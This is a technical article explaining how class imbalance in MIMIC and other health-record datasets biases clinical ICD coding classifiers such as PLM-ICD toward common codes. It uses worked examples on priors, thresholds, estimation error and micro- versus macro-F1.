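# Bias toward common diseases in clinical text classifiers trained on imbalanced health records

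## Clinical notes, diagnosis codes and the long tail

A clinical text classifier is a model that assigns one or more diagnoses, or diagnosis codes, to a clinical note. Researchers train these models on old notes that hospital staff have already coded. These records may include thousands of stays with high blood pressure but only a handful with an inherited disorder of the urea cycle, so the models tend to do well on common conditions and miss uncommon ones.

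The codes, such as E86.0 for dehydration, usually come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. Their main use in the United States is billing. After a patient goes home, a clinical coder usually turns the record of the stay into ICD codes, which place the stay in a payment group with a set rate, according to *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025). In Scotland the codes feed a national dataset for health planning and epidemiology, according to *Automated Clinical Coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022). A Scottish coder handles about 60 cases a day, at seven or eight minutes each, and backlogs can still run to several months.

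Coding departments are therefore the main users. Most use assisted coding, in which software suggests codes and a person decides. Full automation is further off, at least for whole records. Gan and colleagues checked six models that Joakim Edin's group rebuilt for a benchmark study, *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023). None got the complete set of codes right in more than 1.1% of hospital stays, while human coders managed 54% in a British sample of 50 stays. The gap is very large, although the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different countries and coding rules.

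### Coding a record and making a diagnosis

Two tasks go under the name of assigning diagnoses to text, and rarity causes different trouble in each.

The first is coding a finished record. The usual input is the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay, when the diagnosis is normally settled and written down. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who came in with vomiting and diarrhoea. Her doctors attributed the episode to viral gastroenteritis, which had kept her from taking her hydrocortisone and so led to an adrenal crisis. The codes include viral intestinal infection, dehydration and primary adrenocortical insufficiency. Coding a record like this mostly means finding the right phrase among some 1,500 words and matching it to the official wording, which can be quite different. For example, a note may have "former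 smoker" where the ICD has a personal history of tobacco use.

The second task is diagnosing from findings. The input is what a doctor knows before anyone has named the disease (symptoms, examination, test results), and the output is a disease or a ranked list of candidates. For the same woman on arrival, a model would have to infer adrenal crisis from vomiting and a history of steroid tablets, even though a stomach bug alone would explain most of the findings. In coding, the text usually names the rare disease, and the model has to link that name to a code that hardly ever appears in its training data. A model diagnosing from findings has no name to link, and some common disease often fits nearly as well.

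Coding and diagnosis overlap a little. In the printed extract of the woman's note, the sign of her hypothyroidism is a drug, levothyroxine, so a coder or model working from that passage would have to infer the condition. Still, a good coding score is weak evidence that a model can diagnose, because the doctor who wrote the summary has already done the hard work of diagnosis.

### Probabilities, thresholds and F1

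Coding is a multi-label classification problem because a note can carry several codes at once. The model computes a separate probability for each code in its list and assigns the code if that probability exceeds a threshold. The table below shows the five codes from the woman's record and three plausible but wrong codes, with invented probabilities.

| Code | In the record? | Probability | Assigned at 0.5? | Assigned at 0.2? |
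|---|---|---|---|---|
| A08.4 viral intestinal infection | yes | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| E86.0 dehydration | yes | 0.84 | yes | yes |
| E03.9 hypothyroidism | yes | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| I10 high blood pressure | no | 0.62 | yes | yes |
| F32.9 depression | yes | 0.41 | no | yes |
| N17.9 acute kidney failure | no | 0.35 | no | yes |
| K52.9 non-infectious gastroenteritis | no | 0.27 | no | yes |
| E27.1 primary adrenocortical insufficiency | yes | 0.22 | no | yes |

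Precision is the share of assigned codes that are right. At a threshold of 0.5 the model assigns four codes, three of them correctly, so precision is 0.75. Recall is the share of the true codes that the model finds: three out of five, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.67 here. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 brings in all five true codes and two more wrong ones. Recall rises to 1, precision drops to 0.63, and F1 ends up at 0.77. Note which code needed the lowest threshold: in this example it is the least common of the five conditions, and also the one that made the stay dangerous.

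Gan and colleagues found several well-known studies that set the decision threshold at 0.5 without giving a reason. Edin and colleagues showed that this hurt most models, and instead chose the single threshold that gave the best micro-F1 (F1 over the pooled decisions on all codes, so that common codes dominate) on notes set aside for tuning. Most later work has done the same, including *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) for the conventional classifiers in its comparison. A code with two training cases therefore gets the same threshold as one with five thousand.

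### The MIMIC records

Most of this research uses the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), a family of databases holding de-identified records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012. In *CoLa-ICD*, Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026) count 52,723 discharge summaries and 8,929 different ICD-9 codes in it. MIMIC-IV starts in 2008 and also covers the wider hospital and the emergency department. PhysioNet, which distributes it, lists 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients. Because American hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015, researchers split these summaries by the version in use at the time. Nguyen and colleagues matched summaries to codes and got 209,359 stays with ICD-9 codes and 122,317 with ICD-10 codes. The ICD-10 stays use 26,096 different codes.

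Those 26,096 codes form a short head of codes with many training cases and a very long tail of codes with few. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding* that over 70% of the codes occur fewer than ten times. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, count 18,143 such codes out of 26,085, or 69.6%. Half of the ICD-10 codes label three summaries or fewer. Cheng and colleagues found only 480 codes with more than 500 training cases.

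The tail matters even though each code in it is rare. Liu and Nguyen found that 30,332 of the ICD-10 summaries, about a quarter, have at least one code that occurs fewer than ten times. In Nguyen and colleagues' split between training and test notes, 6.3% of the ICD-10 codes appear only in the test notes, so a model has no training examples of them.

Published counts for these databases differ, mostly because researchers keep different sets of codes. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) has 16,155 codes, apparently because it keeps the diagnosis codes (ICD-10-CM) and drops the procedure codes that other studies include. Edin and colleagues kept only codes with at least ten occurrences, which makes scores more stable but removes most of the tail before any model is trained.

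| Subset | Summaries | Codes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, ICD-9, all codes | 52,723 | 8,929 | Cheng and colleagues |
| MIMIC-III, ICD-9, ten or more cases | 52,712 | 3,681 | Liu and Nguyen |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-9, all codes | 209,326 | 11,324 | Liu and Nguyen |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-10, all codes | 122,278 | 26,085 | Liu and Nguyen |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-10-CM | 122,304 | 16,155 | *Beyond ICD Codes* |
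| MIMIC-IV, ICD-10, ten or more cases | 122,278 | 7,942 | Liu and Nguyen |

Version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV runs to 2022 and covers 546,028 hospitalizations, according to Brown University's *MIMIC-IV* guide, compared with 431,231 in the release that Nguyen's group used. But the notes are a separate module with its own version number, according to MIT's documentation, so a newer release of the tables does not by itself add new summaries. Cheng and colleagues list 209,326 summaries for the ICD-10 part of version 3.1, but this is almost certainly a mix-up, since the number is identical to the ICD-9 count in the table above. The ICD-10 part has about 122,300.

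The codes are imperfect labels. Nobody checked the MIMIC-III codes a second time, and Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that coders had under-recorded the most frequent codes by up to 35%. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes a further problem in MIMIC-IV. Coders worked from the whole record, but the release pairs their codes with the discharge summary, so some codes have no support in the text that the model gets. One unsupported label matters little for a code with thousands of cases, but it is a third of the examples for a code with three.

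### How PLM-ICD assigns codes

*PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022), short for ICD coding with pretrained language models, has become the standard classifier for this data and performed best in Edin's benchmark. It processes a note in five steps.

The language model inside PLM-ICD accepts a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, typically 512, but an average MIMIC-III summary has about 2,000. PLM-ICD therefore cuts each note into consecutive segments of equal length. Discarding the excess text instead hurts performance. LAAT, an earlier model that could take 4,000 words, fell from a micro-F1 of 57.5% to 47.3% when Huang and colleagues gave it only 512.

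A language model pretrained on biomedical text encodes each token as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its segment. Joining the vectors from all the segments gives a matrix $H$ with one column for each token of the note.

**Label-wise attention.** Each code now picks out the words that bear on it:

$$Z = \tanh(VH), \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(WZ), \qquad D = HA^{\top}.$$

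The model learns the matrices $V$ and $W$, and $W$ has one row for each code. $WZ$ holds a relevance score for each token under each code. The softmax turns each code's scores into positive weights that add up to 1 across the note. Column $D_i$ is then the weighted average of all token vectors, using the weights for code $i$. For dehydration, most of the weight might fall on a few words about vomiting and fluids, and for depression, on the name of an antidepressant.

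Label-wise attention matters most when the list of codes is long. Huang and colleagues compared LAAT, which uses it, with a plain BERT model that compresses the whole note into one vector for all codes. BERT's micro-F1 was about 6 points lower on the 50 most frequent codes (65.4% against 71.5%) and nearly 17 points lower on the full set of some 8,900.

**Scoring.** The model multiplies $D_i$ with a second learned vector for the code, $L_i$, to get a raw score, the logit. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes the logit into a probability between 0 and 1:

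$$p_i = \sigma(\langle L_i, D_i \rangle).$$

**Thresholding.** The model assigns code $i$ if $p_i$ is above the threshold.

During training the model adjusts all its numbers to reduce the binary cross-entropy, with $y_i = 1$ if the record has code $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{i} \bigl[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\bigr],$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of codes. Most of the machinery is common to all codes, so every note helps to train it. Two parts belong to code $i$ alone: its row of $W$, which governs where it looks, and its vector $L_i$, which governs what it makes of the words it finds. A code with three training notes has three positive examples from which to learn both.

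In generative coding, a large language model instead writes out a list of codes as text, so there is no threshold to set.

### Rare codes and rare diseases

Rare codes and rare diseases overlap much less than readers might expect from the names. A rare code is one with few cases in the training data. The cut-off varies. Liu and Nguyen set it at fewer than ten cases in the dataset, while the lowest group in Cheng and colleagues' results has one to ten training cases. A rare disease is one that few people in the population have. WHO and the patient alliance Rare Diseases International set the limit at 1 person in 2,000.

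A model that gets better at rare codes has not necessarily got better at rare diseases. Many rare codes describe ordinary medical problems in unusual circumstances. ICD-9 has a code, E801.3, for a railway accident in which a train hits another object and injures a cyclist. Two of the rare codes that Cheng and colleagues examine in detail belong to a patient who drank bleach in a suicide attempt. Other codes are rare because they are very specific. The American diagnosis list grew about fivefold with ICD-10, to around 68,000 codes, and a common fracture is now split across many codes that differ in the side of the body or the stage of treatment.

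Most rare diseases have no ICD-10 code of their own. Orphanet, a rare-disease database run from Paris, maintains the reference list of these diseases and gives each one a permanent number, the ORPHAcode. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026) count 6,527 rare diseases as of July 2025 in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*. Nearly all of them (97.4%) can be filed under some ICD-10 code, but only 415 (6.4%) have a code that means exactly that disease. The others with a code share broader ones. A list compiled for *Measuring the impact of rare diseases in Tasmania, Australia* matches 5,823 ORPHAcodes to 1,940 Australian ICD-10 codes, about three diseases per code.

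ICD-11 does better, but how much better depends on whether one counts only its statistical codes or its full catalogue. The statistical codes, which are meant for routine reporting, match 958 rare diseases exactly (14.7%). Lucano and colleagues found exact entries for 3,013 (46.2%) in the Foundation, the larger catalogue underlying those codes. WHO gives a higher figure of about 5,500 rare diseases on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, and recommends recording the Foundation identifier because only some of these diseases have a statistical code. Orphanet's matching to ICD-11 is unfinished, which may account for part of the difference.

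A minority of rare diseases accounts for most of the people affected, so counting diseases makes the gap look worse than counting patients would. In *Pareto-principle in rare disease education*, Berger, Grimm and colleagues (2024) looked for the 454 most common rare diseases in the German version of ICD-10. They found specific codes for 49% of those that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000, but only 26% of those that affect 1 to 9 in 100,000. Coverage also differed widely between specialties, with specific codes for 11 of the 12 skin diseases but only one of the 27 eye diseases. MIMIC instead uses the American version, whose longer list may separate some diseases that the WHO version groups together.

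A classifier can only assign codes that are in its list. ICD-9 code 270.6, urea cycle disorder, covers several inherited conditions, including citrullinaemia and ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, so a model that assigns it correctly every time still doesn't identify which disease the patient has. To make its records more specific, Germany has required hospitals since April 2023 to record a second identifier, the Alpha-ID, alongside the ICD code when they bill for a rare disease. The Alpha-ID includes the ORPHAcode.

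## How uneven case counts favour common diseases in training

Even when a disease has its own code, a classifier is more likely to miss it if few training notes carry that code. One reason is that ordinary training builds the class prior (the share of training cases that carry a given label) into the model's scores, so a rare code needs stronger evidence than a common one. The other is that the model often can't learn how doctors describe a disease from only a few notes. Lowering the threshold for assigning the code can compensate for the first problem but not the second.

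### One diagnosis per note

The effect of the prior is easiest to derive when every note $x$ has exactly one diagnosis $y$. The model computes a logit $f_y(x)$ for each diagnosis, and a softmax over the diagnoses gives the probabilities:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}.$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y(x)$ for the correct diagnosis, averaged over all notes. To see where this leads, take a group of notes that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that a share $q$ of them have disease A and the rest disease B. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its average loss on the group is

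$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = q$. So an ideal model with unlimited data gives each diagnosis the probability $P(y \mid x)$ with which it really occurs among such notes. By Bayes' theorem this is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$, and taking logarithms gives the ideal logit:

$$f_y(x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log P(y) + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for all diagnoses, so it cancels out in the softmax. The first term, the log-likelihood, measures how well the note fits the disease. The second term, the log of the prior, does not depend on the note.

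Now suppose that 1,000 training notes have disease A and 10 have disease B. Some phrase appears in 3% of the A notes and 60% of the B notes, which makes it 20 times likelier under B. For a new note with this phrase, the odds of B against A are

$$\frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = 20 \times \frac{10}{1000} = 0.2,$$

so the probability of B is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. In logits, the phrase raises B by $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ relative to A, but the prior lowers it by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Counting notes gives the same answer: the phrase appears in 30 notes with A and 6 with B, and 6 out of 36 is 17%.

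With only this phrase to go on, a model that always answers A makes the fewest mistakes. It also misses every patient with B.

| Rule | Mistakes on A | Mistakes on B | Share of all notes wrong | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 0 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Answer B if the phrase appears | 30 of 1,000 | 4 of 10 | 3.4% | 21.5% |

The last column shows the balanced error, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) aim to minimise in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. The rule that minimises it ignores the prior and picks the disease under which the note is most likely. Here that is B, with a probability of 95% if both diseases are treated as equally common.

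### Many codes per note

With the binary cross-entropy that trains PLM-ICD, the same argument holds for each code on its own: the ideal probability is the share of such notes that have the code. Because the sigmoid converts log-odds into probabilities, the ideal logit for code $i$ is

$$z_i(x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid y_i = 1)}{P(x \mid y_i = 0)} + \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the code's prior. The first fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier the note is with the code than without it. If the text is neutral, this ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and only the prior is left.

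If a code appears on 10 of 100,000 notes, its prior logit is $\log(10/99{,}990) \approx -9.2$. A probability of 0.5 requires a logit of 0, so the text must be about 10,000 times as likely in notes with the code as in notes without it. For a code on a fifth of all notes, the prior logit is −1.4 and the text need only be 4 times as likely.

| Notes with the code, out of 100,000 | Logit for a neutral text | Ratio needed at a threshold of 0.5 | Ratio needed at 0.2 |
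|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −1.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −4.6 | 99 | 25 |
| 100 | −6.9 | 999 | 250 |
| 10 | −9.2 | 9,999 | 2,500 |

Many ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV are rarer than those in the bottom row of the table. A code with three cases starts from log-odds of −10.6, so the text of a record must favour that code by about 41,000 to 1 for the classifier to assign it at a threshold of 0.5.

The name of a disease can supply ratios this large. Suppose the name of an inherited disorder appears in nine of the ten notes with its code, and also in nine of the 99,990 other notes, perhaps because a doctor ruled the disorder out or a relative has it. The ratio is then 9,999 and the probability is exactly 50%. If only one other note contains the name, the probability is 90%. The prior is therefore less of an obstacle in coding a finished record than in diagnosing from findings, where symptoms and test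 results must together reach the same ratio. Four findings that are each ten times more likely with the disease than without it would be enough, but only if they are independent, and findings such as vomiting and dehydration tend to occur together.

### When ten notes are too few

Both derivations assume that the model has accurate likelihoods, which it can rarely learn from ten notes. In the example above, the phrase appeared in six of the ten notes with disease B, giving a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the true rate. If it had appeared in 600 of 1,000 notes, the interval would extend only about three percentage points either side of 60%.

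Small samples can miss relevant wording. If doctors use a phrase for one in five patients with a disease, it has an 11% chance of being absent from ten of those patients' notes and a 51% chance of being absent from three. Small samples can also create misleading associations. Out of 1,000 words that are unrelated to a rare code and each appear in a tenth of all notes, one will on average appear in all three of the code's notes by chance.

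*Improving rare disease classification using imperfect knowledge graph* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of syringomyelia, a fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord. It accounts for 12 of 41,105 training records in a collection of symptom descriptions from a Chinese website where patients consult doctors. A classifier has to learn from those 12 short texts which words, in a vocabulary of almost 60,000, indicate the disease.

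Blanchard, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword-Enhanced Approach to Handle Class Imbalance in Clinical Text Classification*, trained a neural network to assign tumour types and sites to cancer pathology reports, then ran it on every two-word phrase in the training text to see what it had learned. Single phrases were enough to produce a high probability for well-represented sites such as the pituitary gland, but not for rare sites. The best phrase for tumours of the cornea reached only about 0.1, and most of the top five phrases were about the eye in general.

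Giving rare classes more weight in the loss hardly changed these maximum scores. Menon and colleagues prove that such weighting has the same effect as training on data with different priors, so the network's poor results on the cornea came mainly from what it had learned about the words.

Estimation error causes more misses than false alarms for rare codes, because a model that has learned little about a code stays close to the prior, which for a rare code is near zero. Suppose the true likelihood ratio is 90,000 and the model, for lack of examples, learns only half of it on the log scale, a ratio of 300. A code that appears on 10 of 100,000 notes then gets a probability of 3%, while one that appears on a fifth of all notes gets 99% with the same shortfall.

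One way to tell the two causes apart is to add more data from the same hospitals, which reduces the estimation error but leaves the priors roughly unchanged. Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026) did this in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, using 5.8 million records from 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark. They trained the same kind of model on increasingly large sets of these records and scored each version on the same test patients, using ICD-10's three-character categories (such as E66, overweight and obesity).

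| Patients in training | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| 200,000 | 65.8% | 30.5% |
| 500,000 | 69.0% | 41.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 70.1% | 43.6% |
| 1,800,000 | 71.8% | 47.3% |

Macro-F1, which weights every code equally, rose by 22 points, and micro-F1 rose by 12. If the smaller sets were representative samples of the whole, the priors can't explain these gains, so estimation error must account for a good part of the low macro-F1 at 50,000 patients. Even the largest model never predicted 20.1% of the codes, most of which were infrequent.

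### Whether the prior is a bias

Researchers describe the effect of the prior in different terms. Menon and colleagues call it an "undesirable bias towards dominant labels". *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision boundaries of such classifiers as biased toward frequent codes. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Eng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attributes PLM-ICD's weak scores on rare codes to "training-distribution bias". Blanchard and colleagues, by contrast, call the class distribution "useful information" because it indicates how likely a class is before the model reads any text.

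If the classifier is used on patients with the same mix of diseases as its training data, Blanchard's description seems right. The 17% in the worked example is then correct, because about 17 of every 100 patients with such a note have disease B. Ignoring the prior would raise the number of mistakes from 10 to 34, and 30 of those mistakes would be in patients with A.

One objection is that accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a dangerous and treatable disease may matter far more than a false alarm. For example, a 17% chance of adrenal crisis is a good reason to order a blood test. This objection applies to the decision rule and not to the probability itself, which a doctor who sees it can act on.

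The other objection is that the mix of cases in training often differs from the mix where the model is used. Motzfeldt and colleagues point out that PLM-ICD learns its priors from the same intensive-care unit that supplies the test notes, which helps it on that unit's frequent codes. It might do badly at a hospital with a different mix, but they know of no public dataset that would show by how much. Benchmarks built on MIMIC alone cannot reveal this problem. In a specialist clinic where A and B are equally common, the probability of B for the note in the example should be 95%. A model trained at the hospital in the example would still give 17%. "Bias" is a fair word here because the probability is wrong.

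Estimation error is harder to defend on any view. It makes the probabilities worse even where the case counts match reality perfectly.

### Gradients, classifier weights and shared features

Several more specific explanations of how uneven case counts could lead to errors come from research on long-tailed learning, most of it on photographs. These explanations partly overlap with the prior and with estimation error, and the evidence for them in clinical text is limited.

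**Negative examples.** During training, the gradient of the binary cross-entropy with respect to a code's logit is $p_i - y_i$. A note with the code therefore pushes the logit up in proportion to $1 - p_i$, and a note without it pushes the logit down in proportion to $p_i$. Take the code with 10 cases in 100,000 notes, and let the model start at a probability of 0.5. The positive notes push up with a total force of 5 and the negative notes push down with 49,995. The logit falls until the two sides balance, at

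$$10\,(1-p) = 99{,}990\,p,$$

which gives $p = 0.0001$ and a logit of −9.2. Up to this point, the surplus of negative examples is just the means by which the model acquires the prior.

Uneven case counts can further disadvantage rare codes because models learn from small batches of notes. Edin's group has used batches of 16 notes on MIMIC. At that size, one pass through 100,000 notes takes 6,250 batches, and a code that appears in only ten notes is in at most ten of those batches. In the rest, training directly adjusts the code's own weights only to lower its score. Motzfeldt and colleagues also attribute the neglect of rare codes to batches that mirror the label frequencies, but they did not test this explanation separately.

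The softmax behaves similarly. The gradient for the correct class's logit is its probability minus 1, the unadjusted case of a formula in *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021), and the logits of all other classes are pushed down. In *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* (2020), Tan, Wang and colleagues argued that examples of common classes act as negative examples for a rare class so often that the rare class's own learning suffers, and they designed a loss that weakens the downward push. When Menon and colleagues tested a loss of this type on photographs, balanced error fell from 61.6% to 57.3% on one collection with 100 classes but rose from 53.1% to 54.0% on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a large photo collection.

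**Smaller weights for tail classes.** The last step of a classifier uses a separate weight vector for each class, such as $L_i$ in PLM-ICD. If two classes fit an input equally well and both logits are positive, the class with the longer vector gets the larger logit. With logits of 6 and 4, for example, the softmax makes the first class about seven times as probable as the second.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that after ordinary training, classes with more examples had longer weight vectors. When they retrained the classifier on samples balanced by class, the lengths became more alike. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) examines the same pattern on CIFAR-10-LT, a set of small photographs from which examples have been removed to make some classes rare. *Improving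 Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) still attributes the bias toward common classes to these lengths.

However, the pattern depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Menon and colleagues trained the same network on two long-tailed photo sets, in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, vector length increased with class size. With Adam, it was either unrelated to class size or decreased as class size grew. The balanced error was about the same with both optimisers, so short vectors can't be necessary for the bias. Adam and its variants are common in clinical text work. Blanchard's network used Adam, and the Danish coding model used AdamW. I would not expect vector lengths to explain much of the bias in clinical text classifiers, though the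 measurements all come from images.

Common codes supply most of the positive examples used to train the parts of a coding model that all codes share. The training data contain many examples that help the model distinguish heart failure from pneumonia, for instance, but almost none that help it distinguish one urea cycle disorder from another. The model's features might therefore fail to capture a distinction that only rare codes need, in which case adjusting the final scores would not recover it.

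Work on images suggests that this is not the main problem. Kang and colleagues kept the features from ordinary training, rebalanced only the classifier on top, and obtained high accuracy on long-tailed data. Menon and colleagues also took the success of their corrections to the final logits as a sign that the features were good enough. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), however, notes that correcting for the prior assumes each class looks the same in training and in use. This assumption fails for tail classes because, with few training examples, new cases remain scattered in the model's feature space.

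A 2019 result from medical text hints that learned features can make a classifier worse on rare diseases. Li and colleagues compared a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns its own representation of a text, with a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, trained on word counts. The two did about equally well on frequent diseases, but the LSTM did much worse on rare ones, with or without pretrained word vectors. Common diseases may have shaped the LSTM's features, but it could also have too many weights to fit from a dozen examples. Modern coding models start from language models already trained on a great deal of biomedical text, so the result may not apply to them.

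### Codes that occur together

A rare code usually appears alongside other codes. MIMIC records have about 14 codes each, compared with two in the Danish data, so three notes with a rare code also have about 40 other labels between them. The labels don't show which words in a note belong to which code. The model has to learn this by comparing notes, and there are few to compare for a rare code. If two rare codes appear only in the same patient's record, as might happen with the codes for drinking bleach in a suicide attempt, the model cannot learn from the data which words belong to which code.

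A classifier can learn shortcuts, in which it predicts a code from signs of other codes that often appear with it. Suppose that eight of ten patients with a rare kidney disease are on dialysis, and that 2,000 of 100,000 notes mention dialysis. The word then raises the probability of the rare code fortyfold, from 0.01% to 0.4%, which is still much too low for the model to assign it. A patient with the same disease who isn't on dialysis gets a score below the original 0.01%. The shortcut reduces the training loss but identifies hardly any patients with the disease. Links between codes can also be useful, and some models deliberately include them as graphs of related codes.

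Edin and colleagues confirm that rare codes in the Danish records often occur alongside common ones. They also found a related shortcut by manually reviewing predictions with the most influential words highlighted. Where staff regularly assigned codes without documenting the condition in the notes, the model had learned to predict a specialty's codes from administrative details alone. Edin and colleagues did not report whether rare codes were more prone to this. Blanchard's result for the cornea may be similar, since phrases about the eye in general fit all eye tumours and do little to distinguish the rare one.

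### How F1 rises with the number of training cases

Edin's 2023 benchmark study gives the best-known description of the overall effect. According to Motzfeldt and colleagues' summary of it, a code's F1 rises with the logarithm of its frequency up to roughly 100 training examples, then levels off. Going from 10 to 20 training examples therefore helps about as much as going from 50 to 100.

Later results suggest that F1 continues to rise beyond 100 cases. Eng and colleagues tested PLM-ICD on 150 MIMIC-IV notes, chosen to represent rare codes well, and pooled its decisions within three ranges of code frequency. Micro-F1 was 0.227 for codes with up to 100 training cases, 0.471 for those with 101 to 1,000 and 0.656 for those with more than 1,000, with no overlap between the confidence intervals. In the Danish data, codes with fewer than 100 cases did notably worse than the rest, while those with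 more than 10,000 generally had a mean F1 above 0.6.

These studies are not fully comparable. The 2023 benchmark measured F1 for individual codes and excluded those with fewer than ten occurrences, while Eng's pooled scores give more weight to the most common codes within each range. I think the steepest gains come before about 100 cases, with smaller gains continuing well after.

The position of the bend also suggests that estimation error, rather than the prior, is the main obstacle. One hundred cases are about 1 in 1,200 of the ICD-10 summaries in MIMIC-IV, but only 1 in 58,000 of the Danish records. If the prior were the main obstacle, classifiers should do far worse on Danish codes with 100 cases than on American ones, and their poor results should extend to much higher counts. But results are poor below roughly the same number of cases in both datasets. The evidence is weak, because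 the Danish categories are broader and nobody fitted a precise bend to the Danish curve.

Eng and colleagues' results suggest that any inherent difficulty in assigning rare codes is not the main reason classifiers do worse on them. CodeSeeker, the program from *Code Like Humans*, looks codes up in the ICD's index instead of learning them from past cases. Running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 0.560 on the same rare codes, compared with 0.227 for PLM-ICD, and 0.607 on the common ones. So the notes usually contain enough evidence for the rare codes.

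Differences in frequency still leave much of the variation in performance unexplained. Some rare codes in the Danish data had high F1 scores, and some common ones had low scores. Among codes with more than 1,000 training cases, those that staff recorded as a secondary diagnosis more than 80% of the time had a mean F1 below 0.5, compared with more than 0.7 for codes that were mostly primary diagnoses. Staff often left secondary diagnoses out of the record, so the model was trained and tested on incomplete labels for these codes.

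## Measuring performance on rare diseases

Researchers usually summarize a coding model's performance with a few scores computed over thousands of codes. Whether those scores reflect missed rare codes depends on the averaging method, the codes included and the notes used for testing.

### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

For each code $i$, let $TP_i$ be the number of notes to which the model correctly assigns the code, $FP_i$ the number of false alarms and $FN_i$ the number of misses. The F1 of a single code, written in these counts, is $2TP_i/(2TP_i+FP_i+FN_i)$. Micro-F1 adds up the counts of all codes before dividing, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the $N$ codes:

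$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2\sum_i TP_i}{\sum_i (2TP_i + FP_i + FN_i)}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{2TP_i}{2TP_i + FP_i + FN_i}.$$

Suppose a test set has one common code with 900 cases and nine rare codes with 10 cases each. A model finds 810 of the common cases, raises 90 false alarms for the common code and never assigns a rare one. The pooled counts are 810 correct assignments, 90 false alarms and 180 misses, so micro-F1 is 1,620/1,890, or 0.86. The common code has an F1 of 0.90 and the nine others have 0, so macro-F1 is 0.09.

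The table compares this model with three others that make the same 90 false alarms on the common code and none on the rare codes.

| Common cases found | Rare cases found | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 of 900 | none | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 855 of 900 | none | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 810 of 900 | 1 of 10 for each code | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 810 of 900 | 5 of 10 for each code | 0.88 | 0.69 |

Finding 45 more cases of common diseases raises a model's micro-F1 by the same amount as finding 45 more cases of rare ones. Real models can therefore have similar micro-F1 scores but differ in how well they find rare cases. On about 8,000 of the more frequent ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, DualLAAT, a model by Liu and Nguyen, has a micro-F1 of 58.0% and a macro-F1 of 29.9%, while PLM-ICD has 58.5% and 21.1%.

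Macro-F1 gives a code with one test case the same weight as the code for high blood pressure. This makes it a good measure of how many codes a model handles well, but a poor measure of how many patients it codes correctly.

### Why published macro-F1 scores are hard to compare

*Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, the 2023 benchmark by Edin's group, reports that earlier work calculated macro-F1 "sub-optimally" and that correcting this doubles the score. The most likely cause is how earlier work treated codes with no test cases. If the model never assigns one of these codes, its F1 is 0/0, and the software must either count it as zero or leave the code out of the average.

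*Medical code prediction with multi-view convolution and description-regularized label-dependent attention* (2018) found no true cases for 54% of the codes in its full MIMIC-III data, so it reported macro-F1 only for the 50 most frequent codes. If codes without true cases count as zero, even a perfect classifier has a macro-F1 of only 46%. Leaving them out multiplies any model's macro-F1 by 1/0.46, or about 2.2.

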